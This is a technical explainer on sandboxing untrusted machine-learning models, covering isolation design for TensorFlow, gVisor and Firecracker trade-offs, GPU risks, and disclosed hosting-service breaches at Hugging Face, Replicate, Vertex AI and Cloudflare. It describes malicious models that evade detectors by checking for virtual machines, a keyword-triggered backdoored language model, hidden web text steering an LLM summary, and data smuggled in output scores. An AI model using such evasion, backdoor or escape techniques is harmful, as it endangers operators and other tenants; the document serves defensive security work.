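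Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on four attacks designed to avoid detection, including one that delayed its action and one that checked whether it was running in a virtual machine. DynaHug caught all four, detecting the virtual-machine check because it involved extra file reads. This is encouraging, but they tested only one example of each technique and otherwise assume that attackers don't try to detect the monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that RE-MOAT can resist such attackers. They also say they know of no model on a public site that hides from analysis, but such a model would be the hardest to detect by running it.

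Static scanning helps here because it can read the parts of a model that didn't run. In the image classifier, the file-writing op is in `saved_model.pb` whether or not the test reaches it. Static scanners can't inspect code that a model downloads later, but a dynamic detector might catch it. It therefore makes sense for a site to use both, as recommended by Ali and Case and by Digregorio and colleagues.

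A dynamic detector needs its own sandbox because the analyst is running the suspected attack. Kellas and colleagues point out that ModelTracer detects a forbidden command only after the model has called it. By then, a model on an ordinary workstation might already have sent a password to the attacker. Disconnecting the network prevents this, and the monitor can still record the attempt to connect, but the analyst won't learn what the attacker's server would have sent back. Ali and Case ran their tests in isolated virtual machines that contained no sensitive data.

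## A sandbox for one untrusted model

Suppose a company has photographed 1,000 machine parts and wants to check them for defects. A stranger has published a SavedModel that gives each photo ten scores, one per type of defect. The company can't verify that the model is harmless, so it runs it in a sandbox.

The company needs nothing from the model except 10,000 numbers. The model therefore has no legitimate need for a network connection, a password or permanent storage, which makes the sandbox much easier to build. Following TensorFlow's security policy, the company assumes that the model can run any code in the process that loads it, so each control must work even after an attacker has taken over that process.

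### Two processes

The company divides the work between two programs. A supervisor, which the company wrote and trusts, prepares the photos and checks the results. A worker loads the model in TensorFlow and runs it. The two programs must run as separate processes because code that takes over a process can read all of its memory. If the supervisor loaded the model, the model could copy the company's passwords from memory without opening a file.

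The worker runs under a user account that owns no files and has no administrator rights. Sandbox2, Google's library for isolating Linux programs, uses the same division. According to *Sandbox2 Explained*, an unsandboxed "executor" sends a policy to a "sandboxee", which applies the policy to itself. If the sandboxee does this before loading the model, the operating-system kernel won't let the model lift the restrictions afterwards.

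### Files, credentials and the network

Linux can give a process its own view of part of the system, known as a namespace. The company uses one namespace to decide which files exist for the worker:

- the model directory, read-only;
- Python, TensorFlow and the libraries they need, also read-only;
- an empty temporary directory that the worker may write to.

Sandbox2 can map directories in this way and find a program's libraries automatically, and NsJail also supports read-only mounting. The home directory isn't on the list, so a ReadFile op that tries to read a login key fails because the file doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The read-only setting stops the model from altering its own files or TensorFlow's, which a later job might load.

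gVisor, a sandbox from Google, has a quick-test command that by default lets the sandboxed program read the host's entire filesystem. The command is suitable for checking whether gVisor works, but using it to run a malicious model would expose the company's files.

Sharing files with the host can also reveal information. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines leaks through the page cache, where an operating system keeps recently read files in memory. The paper notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host. The company can reduce this risk by giving each job its own copy of the model directory.

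A program can inherit access keys through environment variables, as well as files that its parent had already opened. The supervisor should therefore start the worker with an empty environment and close every open file except the channel between them. Many cloud machines also have an internal network address, 169.254.169.254, where programs can look up details of the machine and sometimes obtain credentials. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends blocking this address for sandboxed programs in some configurations.

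The company also gives the worker no network access. Sandbox2 puts the sandboxed process in a separate network namespace unless the developer asks for unrestricted networking. Without a connection, a DebugIdentityV3 node can't send a tensor to the attacker's server.

If the worker runs in a virtual machine, the company should leave out the virtual network card as well as blocking traffic. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) describes a flaw in how Linux handles network checksums that was disclosed in October 2026. A program in a virtual machine could send misleading checksum data through its virtual card, and the host would process it. Researchers used this to leak host memory from production sandboxes at the web-hosting company Vercel. In their own laboratory, they ran code on the host with full administrator rights. Wallen, in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, places the flaw in KVM, the part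 of Linux that runs virtual machines, but Blanco traces it to the host's networking code. If Blanco is right, a virtual machine without a network card could not have triggered it.

### Filtering system calls

The worker can still make system calls, and each one runs code in the operating-system kernel that may contain a bug. An attacker who exploits such a bug could escape the namespaces, because the kernel enforces them. A system-call filter reduces how much kernel code the attacker can reach.

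Linux's original filter, seccomp, let a process only read, write, exit and return from a signal. Its successor, seccomp-bpf, lets a developer write custom rules. Google describes a very strict policy that allows only reading from standard input and writing to standard output. Under that policy, an attacker who took over the process could do nothing "more nefarious than producing bad output".

TensorFlow needs more system calls than that, because it has to reserve memory, start threads and read the model's files. The company can record which calls a trusted model makes and use them as a first draft of the permitted list. It should refuse calls that start other programs, open network connections or inspect other processes. The worker can import TensorFlow first, apply the filter and then load the model, so the filter doesn't have to allow much of TensorFlow's start-up activity. Applying the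 filter after loading would be too late because the model's initializers would already have run.

gVisor's developers point out that a filter needs tailoring to each program to be useful, and that some single calls, such as `ioctl`, give access to so many functions that a safe rule can be very hard to write. Sandbox2 has command-line settings that disable the whole policy for testing, so the company has to make sure nobody leaves one on.

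### Limiting memory, time and processes

A model can do damage using only the resources it is allowed to use. The `tf.tile` example from TensorFlow's earlier policy tries to allocate 4 terabytes of memory, and an infinite loop can occupy a processor indefinitely. TensorFlow's maintainers don't treat a model that exhausts a server's resources as a vulnerability, because operators can set their own limits.

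Linux does this with control groups, or cgroups, which limit the resources a group of processes can use. The company might allow the worker 8 gigabytes of memory, four processor cores and 200 processes or threads. It also limits the size of the temporary directory. The supervisor separately enforces a deadline of, say, 20 minutes, because a limit on processor time wouldn't catch a model that sleeps, which uses almost no processor time.

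Sandboxing software doesn't necessarily set these limits. According to its *Security Model*, gVisor relies on the host's cgroups to protect against resource exhaustion. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five sandbox products in their default settings. Only the gVisor product limited the number of processes, and its limit was 76,946.

### Loading, converting and starting again

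Any step that interprets the model belongs in the worker, including loading it, listing its ops with TensorFlow's loader and converting it to another format. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) identified around 45,000 repositories across five hosting platforms that run arbitrary code while a model loads. Most of that code may be harmless, but the company can't assume that this model is.

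Converting an untrusted model doesn't make the result trustworthy. If the company uses the worker to extract the weights into a safetensors file, the model could take over the worker before the worker writes the file. The supervisor therefore has to check the file's header and sizes as it would for any untrusted file. It could then use the weights in its own program, outside TensorFlow's graph format.

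After the job, the company destroys the worker, its temporary directory and any virtual machine it ran in. Any file the model planted disappears before another program can use it, and any process the model left running ends. The model also can't save Monday's photos and return them among Tuesday's results.

To save time, the company can import TensorFlow once, save a copy of that environment, and start every job from the copy. It has to save the copy before loading any untrusted model, or every later job will start with whatever changes the model made.

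The same study found that much of the malicious code on these platforms checks for virtual-machine software, presumably to avoid analysis. Such a check lets the code evade a detector, but it doesn't defeat this design, because code that stays inactive in a sandbox never carries out its attack if the company runs the model only there.

### A narrow channel for numbers

The supervisor turns each photo into an array of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each. At four bytes per value, the array takes up 602,112 bytes. The worker has to return ten scores per photo, or 40 bytes, so the result for all 1,000 photos is exactly 40,000 bytes.

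The number, order and type of the scores are fixed in advance, so the worker doesn't need to describe them. The supervisor reads 40,000 bytes, rejects the job if the worker sends more or fewer, and treats each group of four as a number. It also rejects the special value "not a number" and any score outside the range from 0 to 1.

Accepting a more flexible message would be a serious mistake. Python's standard tools for passing objects between processes use pickle. If the supervisor received results through them, a malicious worker could send a pickle that ran code in the supervisor, outside the sandbox. The supervisor also shouldn't open a file path chosen by the worker, since the path could lead to one of the company's private files.

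Google offers tools for building this kind of channel. Sandbox2 can send messages with a stated type and length. Google's *Sandboxed API Explained* describes a layer on top of Sandbox2 that lets a trusted program call functions in a sandboxed C or C++ library and provides types for copying data between the program's memory and the library's. These tools make mistakes in passing data less likely, but the supervisor still has to decide which values it will accept.

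### Chrome's rules for models and their outputs

Google's Chrome browser runs models on users' computers, and Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* explain when developers should sandbox one. The guidelines apply Chrome's "rule of 2", under which code should have no more than two of three risky properties: it processes untrustworthy data, it is written in a language that allows memory errors, or it runs with high privileges. The software that runs models is usually written in such a language, so a model that processes untrustworthy images, audio or video has to run in a sandbox.

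Chrome's developers can instead have a separate sandboxed process decode the image and send the model only the pixels. This option would suit the company if its photos came from the public, because an image decoder can have memory errors too. Splitting text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads, doesn't count as complex processing under the guidelines.

The rules also depend on where the model came from. If Chrome can verify a model's source, for example because its own update system delivered it, the developers consider the model as safe as other Chrome code. They don't trust a website's model in the same way, so a trusted process has to make sure that the model can reach only the right set of operations. This combines an allowlist with a sandbox.

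All output from a model that takes untrustworthy input counts as untrustworthy, because an attacker who controls part of the input might be able to steer the whole output. For example, a web page could contain hidden text that changes a language model's summary of it. For the same reason, Chromium forbids using a model to make dangerous data safe. The output must either be parsed in a sandboxed process or consist only of safe types, such as an array of floating-point numbers.

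In the company's case, a stranger wrote the model, so its output would be untrustworthy even if every photo were genuine. A fixed array of numbers is at least easy to parse correctly. If the model returned text, the supervisor would also have to keep that text from being interpreted as a command, a database query or web page code.

### What an attacker still has to defeat

Several kinds of sandbox can enforce the restrictions on files, networks and system calls. They differ mainly in how much software separates the worker from the host.

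| Isolation | What handles the worker's system calls | What an attacker who controls the worker must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container, such as Docker | The host's operating-system kernel | The host's operating-system kernel, through a broad default filter, or the container software |
| nsjail or Sandbox2 | The host's operating-system kernel | The host's operating-system kernel, through the calls the company permits |
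| gVisor | A substitute for the operating-system kernel, written in Go | The substitute, then the host's operating-system kernel through a narrow filter |
| Firecracker | A separate operating-system kernel in a small virtual machine | Usually the virtual machine's operating-system kernel, then Firecracker or KVM |

**Plain containers** package a program with its files and run it in namespaces. Docker's default filter blocks 44 system calls, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 361 that it always allows. They also estimate that public databases gained about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws in the two years to May 2026. A program in a container could reach only some of these, but it might need only one to escape. They also found four published flaws in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, that could each help an attacker escape. Several of these arise while runc sets up a container's files,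 so an attacker who supplies only a model may not be able to use them.

A careless setting can weaken a container further. Daytona, one of the five products in the study, started its containers in a privileged mode that turned off Docker's default filter.

**nsjail and Sandbox2** use the same Linux features as containers, but their advantage is that a developer can write a stricter policy. gVisor's developers, who have a rival product, say that a program confined only in this way is still "one system call away from host compromise". The description is fair, because an attacker can take over the host if one of the permitted calls has an exploitable flaw.

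**gVisor** adds another layer by handling the worker's system calls itself. When the worker requests its own process ID, for example, gVisor looks it up in a table without calling the host. gVisor's main component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. A separate process, the Gofer, provides access to files.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry's own filter allowed 84 system calls. In its usual configuration, the Sentry can't create network connections on the host. An attacker would therefore normally need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another to reach the host. None of the three gVisor flaws published in the two years they studied was an escape to the host. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, its developers generally assign CVE numbers to gVisor-specific flaws that cross the sandbox boundary,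 so they treat gVisor as a security boundary, which a TensorFlow graph is not.

**Firecracker**, which Amazon developed, runs a small virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. An attacker who takes over that copy controls only the virtual machine and must still exploit Firecracker's virtual devices or KVM to reach the host. Firecracker filters the system calls of each of its own threads, and a companion program called the jailer places it in namespaces and removes its privileges. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 55 permitted system calls.

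Two Firecracker flaws published in 2026 weakened this protection. One let a virtual machine corrupt Firecracker's memory by writing out of bounds, and in the other, the jailer could overwrite files on the host. Neither had a published exploit that ran code on the host from inside the virtual machine.

Neither gVisor nor Firecracker is clearly safer. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" in one document and warn in another against assuming that virtualization makes a system more secure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also decline to rank the products they tested overall. They tested whether sandboxed code could reach 14 features that attackers have used against Linux. The gVisor product exposed five, a Firecracker product seven and Daytona 11. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because code in a virtual machine may reach a feature of the virtual machine's Linux without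 reaching the host's.

They also ran 28 checks for details of the host that sandboxed code could read. Firecracker exposed none, and gVisor exposed two, including the host's total memory. Daytona exposed ten, including the disks' serial numbers. A malicious model could use such details to recognize a particular company's computer.

Either gVisor or a small virtual machine is a reasonable choice for this job. A plain container would stop WriteFile from damaging the company's files, but offers much less protection if an attacker exploits a flaw in the operating-system kernel.

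### What the isolation costs

Published start-up times depend heavily on what the researchers included. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured complete container starts and also presents a competing product, Edera.

| System | Time to start a container |
|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 seconds |
| gVisor | 0.68 seconds |
| Kata Containers, which also uses virtual machines | 1.9 seconds |
| Firecracker | 2.4 seconds |

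*Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) found that a new Firecracker virtual machine took just over 150 milliseconds to boot, including the rest of the container setup. It also found that loading a saved state could reduce this time.

Any of these startup times is negligible if one environment handles a whole job of 1,000 photos. With a fresh environment for every photo, starting Firecracker 1,000 times would take 40 minutes at 2.4 seconds each, compared with two and a half minutes at 150 milliseconds. The worker would also have to load the model each time.

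gVisor barely slows a running model's arithmetic because the processor executes those instructions directly. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports minimal overhead for a TensorFlow program that trained a small image network, even with gVisor's old, slow method of intercepting system calls. Opening many files adds more overhead, so gVisor may slow down loading a model more than running it.

Larger tests gave similar results, though the source has an interest in the outcome. A post by the Chinese financial-technology company Ant, published by gVisor (2021), reports an overhead below 1% for 70% of the company's applications and below 3% for another 25%. Ant's engineers had put considerable work into optimizing gVisor. If the defect model took ten minutes to run, a 1% overhead would add 6 seconds and a 3% overhead would add 18.

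gVisor's guide says that the sandbox adds no overhead to ordinary memory access, but *Goldilocks Isolation* found that copying memory was noticeably slower in both gVisor and Firecracker. The company could check whether sandboxing would slow its own model by timing a trusted model of similar size with and without the sandbox.

### What a GPU changes

The design so far uses only the CPU. A GPU can run large models much faster, but using one gives the worker access to the GPU's driver. Much of the driver runs in the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw there could let the worker take over the host.

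gVisor can't answer GPU requests itself as it does most system calls. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy, which copies each request and passes it to Nvidia's driver on the host. nvproxy forwards only requests on an allowlist for that driver version. By default it permits calculation and basic management but not graphics or video.

The allowlist blocks attacks that rely on requests it doesn't permit. But if a permitted request has a flaw, the worker can exploit it despite gVisor. gVisor also doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes directly. Its developers tell users to keep Nvidia's driver up to date whether or not they use gVisor. Because gVisor supports only particular driver versions, a company may have to update both together.

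Google Cloud uses gVisor in GKE Sandbox, its service for running untrusted containers. The service supports Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPU chips, but Google warns that the sandbox doesn't protect against every driver flaw. Google also recommends against letting several sandboxed programs take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them.

The software that connects a GPU to a container can also have flaws. The security company Wiz found a container escape in Nvidia's Container Toolkit. A privileged helper in the toolkit adds the GPU devices and libraries before runc has finished setting up the container's security boundaries. The attack needed a malicious container image, so someone who supplied only a model couldn't have used it directly.

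NVIDIA (2026) says its OpenShell sandbox still limits access to files, networks and system calls when a user adds a GPU. Those limits are useful, but they don't fix flaws in the GPU driver, which the worker can now reach.

A fresh environment may not fully reset a GPU either. TensorFlow's maintainers warn that hardware flaws might let an attacker leave malicious code running on the GPU. The company can avoid these problems by running the model only on the CPU. If each photo takes a tenth of a second, the job takes less than two minutes. If a model really needs a GPU, a separate machine with no other work or private data on it would be safer.

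### Five attacks against the finished design

The table assumes that the company has configured every control correctly and that the model has taken over the worker.

| Attack | What stops or limits it | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| File leak: the model looks for a login key and sends it away | The key isn't in the worker's files, environment or memory, and there is no network | Read the photos, the model and the software in the sandbox |
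| Network message: the model contacts the attacker's server | The worker has no network connection, and the filter refuses new ones | Put information in the scores |
| Planted file: the model writes a script for another program to run | Only the temporary directory is writable, and the company deletes it after the job | Use the file inside the sandbox until the job ends |
| Memory corruption: a flaw in Conv2D lets the model run machine code | The same limits apply to the new code, and the filter blocks many routes into the operating-system kernel | Return false scores or try to exploit the sandbox itself |
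| Resource exhaustion: the model fills memory, loops forever or starts thousands of processes | Cgroups limit memory, processors and processes, and the supervisor ends the job at its deadline | Make this job fail and waste up to 20 minutes |

Several rows depend on more than one control. If someone accidentally left a key in the model directory, the model could read it but would have no network connection to send it over. The company would still need to keep the scores from reaching the stranger, because the model could encode the key in them.

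None of these controls checks whether a prediction is correct. A model might approve every cracked part, or only those with a small mark that the attacker chose. The company can compare the model's scores with its inspectors' labels for photos they have already reviewed, which would reveal a generally bad model. This comparison would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a rare mark, so the company shouldn't rely on the scores alone to decide whether a critical part is safe.

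The model can also hide data in its permitted outputs. Suppose the company publishes the scores and the stranger reads them. Changing the last eight bits of a 32-bit score changes it by at most about 0.003%, so the ten scores for a photo can carry ten bytes without looking unusual. The whole job can leak 10,000 bytes this way, enough for a small copy of one of the photos.

Rounding each score to two decimal places would remove those hidden bits. Publishing only the most likely defect would leave at most 3.3 bits per photo, or about 415 bytes for the job, and the model would have to give wrong answers to use much of that. Starting a fresh worker for every photo would keep each result from containing data about the other photos. The simplest precaution is to keep the scores private, since hidden data is harmless if the attacker never sees it.

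The sandbox can have flaws too, as two attacks on KVM showed in the summer of 2026. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports a public exploit that could crash the host from inside a virtual machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* adds that an attacker might be able to run code on the host. A second flaw, Zapscape, was worse in practice, because its discoverer demonstrated a way to run commands on the host with full administrator rights (The Hacker News, 2026).

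Both flaws involve nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run another. The defect model doesn't need it, so the company can turn it off, as Red Hat recommends for the first flaw. The company shouldn't assume that a product has already done so, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that arrakis, one of the five products they examined, made KVM available to ordinary programs inside its virtual machines.

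The company also has to install updates for the sandbox. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked e2b, another of the five products, its default version of Firecracker hadn't changed for 399 days. Even an up-to-date sandbox can have an undiscovered flaw, which is a reason to run it on a machine that holds only the credentials and data the job needs.

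## Services that run many customers' models

A company that tests one untrusted model can withhold nearly everything from it, including network access, passwords and other people's data. Isolation is harder for a hosting service, which runs models from thousands of customers, often called tenants, on machines that share storage, internal networks and GPUs. The service has to assume that any customer can run code inside their own model's process, so its security depends on preventing that code from reaching anyone else's models or data.

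Since 2024, researchers have tested this at several large services. They often didn't need to break out of a container, because the service had left a credential, a network connection or a storage permission accessible to the model.

### TensorFlow's advice to operators

TensorFlow has two kinds of server with very different risks. One of them, `tf.train.Server`, lets several machines work on one calculation. According to TensorFlow's security policy, it has no authorization by default, sends messages unencrypted and runs any graph it receives without checking it. Anyone who can connect to the server can run arbitrary code with the permissions of the user who started it. The maintainers intend it only for internal communication.

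A hosting service can't assume that its internal network is safe, because customers' models may be running there. Suppose customer A's model runs in a sandbox that hides the host's files but leaves the internal network open, while customer B is training a model on several machines connected through `tf.train.Server`. A's model can send one of those machines a graph with a ReadFile node. The graph runs outside A's sandbox with B's permissions and returns B's file to A's model. The maintainers advise operators to isolate models' networks partly to stop customers from running graphs "under another tenant's identity".

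ModelServer, from the separate TensorFlow Serving package, answers prediction requests. TensorFlow's maintainers explained in the earlier policy that it also has no authentication by default, but runs only the graphs its operator has configured. A stranger could therefore send inputs to those graphs but couldn't submit a new one. The maintainers considered it safe to connect ModelServer directly to an untrusted network only if somebody had carefully audited the graphs. They have since dropped this passage. A hosting service could rarely have met that condition, because its customers supply the graphs.

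ModelServer can also load several SavedModels and run them in parallel. This works well for a company serving its own models, but not for customers who don't trust each other, because a model that takes over the server process can read the weights and inputs of every other model in it. Each customer therefore needs a separate server process in a separate sandbox.

The maintainers leave this isolation to the operator and don't treat its absence as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. They take the same view of resource exhaustion, for which they suggest rate limits, access controls and monitors that restart broken servers. A restart won't help much if the server then reloads the model that crashed it. If ten customers share that server, one customer's faulty model may keep the other nine offline until the operator removes it.

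### Hugging Face's inference service

In April 2024, Wiz reported that its researchers had run their own code on Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets people try a model without installing it. They uploaded an altered copy of a public language model in pickle format. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labeled the dangerous ones, but it still ran them because many users depended on the format. One version of Wiz's model answered questions normally but ran a command when a message contained a chosen keyword.

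The code ran in a container under Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines. From the container, the researchers could reach the cloud provider's internal metadata address and obtain the identity of the machine underneath. With that identity, they could list the containers in the group and read stored secrets. Wiz says an attacker could have used these secrets to move further into the system and reach other customers' models, but it doesn't describe opening one. Its summary also mentions "container escape techniques", but its detailed account describes only the use of credentials.

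Wiz recommended a setting in Amazon's newer metadata service that limits how many network steps a reply can travel. With a low enough limit, the reply reaches the machine but not a container running on it.

The researchers found a different problem in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications. Running applications were well isolated, but customers also supply the instructions for building their application's container image, and code in the build step had more access. It could read and overwrite every image in an internal registry that several customers shared. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy, and isolating the running applications would not have prevented it.

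Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit, though it didn't list the changes. It had considered banning pickle but kept it, with scanning, warnings and stronger separation around the areas where models run. It called this compromise "a burden on our engineering and security teams" and complained that large technology and security companies had contributed little to a solution. It also said it might eventually drop pickle. Pickle models were still common on the site almost a year later.

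### Replicate's shared network

Replicate's customers upload whole containers, so they can run code there without a special technique. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a test that Wiz disclosed to Replicate in January 2024. The researchers had administrator rights inside their own container, but isolation kept them from easily escaping to the host machine or sending commands to Kubernetes.

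Replicate had divided the work much like the supervisor and worker in the previous section. A trusted program called the director ran beside each model, gave it instructions and communicated with the rest of Replicate. The director and the model were separate processes but shared a network namespace, where the model had permission to inspect and alter traffic. The director used an unencrypted connection to a queue that held many customers' requests and results.

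The researchers could therefore insert their own commands into a connection that the director had already authenticated. They tested this on a request from another of their own accounts. They received the prompt and the prediction, and showed that they could change the prediction before it reached the customer.

In Replicate's reply, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke say the company already knew it needed to encrypt this traffic, but thought the containers' network isolation gave it more time. It had overlooked the shared namespace. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after Wiz suggested it, Replicate removed the special network permissions from all model containers. Since 20 February, it has encrypted all internal traffic from the models' environments. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

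Encrypting the connection earlier would have protected the requests even with the shared namespace. Replicate had postponed encryption because it trusted another protection that wasn't working.

### Broad permissions in Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for training and running models. A customer's deployed models run in a "tenant project", a separate area that Google manages. *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, describes what a malicious model could reach from there.

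The model ran under a service account, an identity that Google Cloud gives to programs. The account could read, but not change, the files of every model deployed from the same customer project. The researchers copied these models, including adapters, which are the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google's console didn't let customers export those language models. In a separate flaw, code in a custom training job ran under an account that could read and write all of the project's storage.

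Both flaws exposed data within one customer's project, not between customers. But if several teams in a company shared a project and one of them deployed a model from a public site, the model's author could steal the other teams' models.

Google said it had fixed these specific issues. But in *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) obtained credentials for a service account with the same name. With them, Hadad could still read the files of other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete TensorFlow model with its trained weights. The 2024 fixes evidently hadn't restricted the account to a single deployment.

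Hadad also found a way for an outsider to get a malicious model into a customer's project. If the customer hadn't chosen a storage area, Google's Python software for Vertex AI copied the uploaded model to one with a predictable name. It checked that the area existed but not who owned it. If the name wasn't already taken, someone in an unrelated organization could claim it, receive the customer's model and replace it before Google's service read it about 2.5 seconds later.

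Google added a random part to the name in March 2026 and added an ownership check in April, in version 1.148.0. Customers install this software themselves, so anyone who still has a vulnerable version needs to update. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no exploitation in the wild. Both fixes concern the upload, and Hadad doesn't report any change to the service account's permissions.

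Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a similar problem with AI agents on Vertex AI. The default account for a deployed agent could read all the storage in the customer's project and some of Google's private container images. Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers fix the problem by giving each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs. Customers who keep the default account may still have the problem.

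Google also told Unit 42 that the account couldn't alter the images it used in production. If so, the flaw was less dangerous than the one in Hugging Face's registry, because an attacker who can overwrite an image, rather than just read its code, can put their own code into other customers' applications.

### The software that connects containers to GPUs

A service can also lose its isolation while setting up a container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the privileged helper in Nvidia's Container Toolkit inherited settings from the container image (CVE-2025-23266). A malicious image could use those settings to make the helper load the attacker's code, giving the attacker full administrator rights on the host. On a shared machine, the attacker could then read or change every other customer's models and data.

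At services that accept whole containers, any customer could have tried this. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), lists no exploitation, but it dates from only three days after Nvidia's announcement.

Updating the toolkit to 1.17.8 is no longer enough, because a newer flaw affects versions up to 1.19.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes the flaw, which was reported in July 2026. An attacker may be able to run code and gain extra permissions by changing something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat rates the severity at 8.5 out of 10 and offers no workaround, so operators need version 1.19.1.

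Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that a shared service needs at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. It says it used similar escapes to gain access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean a few months before the 2025 flaw became public. Replicate's network fixes from 2024 couldn't have prevented such an escape.

Virtual machines are stronger but can fail too, as PwnEscape showed at Vercel. Leaking host memory is worse for a hosting service than for the company with the photos of machine parts, because that memory may contain other customers' data.

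### Data left on shared GPUs and disks

Customers who share a GPU may be able to learn about each other's work without escaping their sandboxes. Programs on the same GPU compete for its memory and other resources, so an attacker's program can carry out a side-channel attack by timing its own operations and inferring from the delays what another program is doing. TensorFlow's maintainers warn that such attacks might leak data from other models, and ask people to report these flaws to the hardware's manufacturer.

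A leak at Cloudflare in 2026 had a simpler cause. The company's Workers AI service ran GLM-5.3, a large language model, for many customers. Citing Cloudflare's account, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that one group of GPUs processed each prompt and stored intermediate results in a cache, then passed the cache to another group, which wrote the answer. To save time, the software wrote new data over the old instead of erasing the cache between requests.

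Cloudflare had configured the model for up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the first group of GPUs had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this before launch but expected SGLang, the open-source program that ran the model, to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang accepted them instead. With a prompt of 700,000 tokens, 18,720 tokens didn't fit, and the GPUs generating the answer apparently used leftover data in place of the missing results.

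Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, contained text from other customers' requests. Security researcher Gadi Evron reported the problem, and Cloudflare fixed it on 9 September. According to Cloudflare, no other model on the service was affected. Other companies that run SGLang with the same division of work should update it.

This leak shows that customers can receive each other's data even when nobody has uploaded a malicious model. It came from a software fault, so it isn't evidence of how practical side-channel attacks are. Erasing the cache between requests would have prevented the leak but made the service somewhat slower. A test that checked whether the service really rejected an overlong prompt would also have prevented it.

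Disks can have the same problem. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its container service could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads. Cloudflare says it has fixed the flaw, which outside researchers found.

### What a better process sandbox would have prevented

The sandbox in the previous section has no network connection or credentials and returns only a fixed set of numbers. The table shows an estimate of how much this sandbox would have helped in each case.

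| Failure | What customers or deployments shared | Would that sandbox have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's Inference API | The identity of the machine | Yes, the model couldn't have reached the metadata address |
| Hugging Face's Spaces | A registry that builds could overwrite | Only if the build step ran in a similar sandbox |
| Replicate | The director's network and a request queue | Yes, the model would have had its own network namespace |
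| Vertex AI deployments | A service account for the whole project | Probably, the model couldn't have requested the account's credentials |
| Vertex AI uploads | Storage names across all of Google Cloud | No, though it would have limited what the replacement model could do |
| Container Toolkit | A privileged helper on the host | No, the helper works outside the sandbox |
| Cloudflare's GLM-5.3 | GPU memory | No, the leak didn't involve malicious code |

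A hosting service can keep credentials away from a customer's model by having a trusted program fetch the model from storage and pass it to the worker. That program should use credentials that open only one customer's files, so that a mistake exposes only that customer. Each build should be able to write only to its own customer's images. Internal services should authenticate and encrypt every connection, since a customer's code may be running on the same network.

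### The cost of separate machines

Giving each customer a separate machine is the most direct way to stop customers from attacking each other through a shared one, but this is expensive with GPUs. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) write that one GPU from Nvidia's recent Blackwell series costs more than a typical car and uses more energy than a family's house.

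The extra cost of giving each customer a dedicated GPU depends mostly on how often the customer uses it. Suppose a service has 200 customers, and each keeps one GPU busy for 3% of the day. Together they need six GPUs on average. If the service doubled that number to cover busy periods, it could manage with 12 shared GPUs, but it would need 200 dedicated ones, almost 17 times as many. For a customer whose model runs all day, a dedicated GPU adds little or no cost. Hugging Face offers a shared Inference API for trying models and dedicated infrastructure for companies that use them in production.

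A cheaper option is to give each customer a whole machine for a limited time and reset it before the next customer arrives. If each turn lasts ten minutes and resetting the machine and loading the next model takes two, the machine spends a sixth of its time on changeovers. Longer turns reduce that share but make other customers wait longer. The reset has to clear GPU memory and disks properly, or the next customer could find leftover data.

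Customers can't always tell which arrangement they are getting. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (August 2026) criticized isolation at neoclouds, newer companies that rent out GPUs. One provider they tested used vCluster, software that gives each customer a separate set of Kubernetes controls. vCluster's maker replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had ignored its documentation and explicit recommendations. The provider had chosen a mode in which different customers' containers still run on the same machines. This can look like a private system to each customer, but a single container escape could expose the others.

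Separate machines don't fix permissions that are too broad. Google kept customers' Vertex AI deployments in separate tenant projects, but a model could still read other models' files because the models shared a service account. Restricting that account's permissions would cost far less than buying more GPUs, so a service should do it first.
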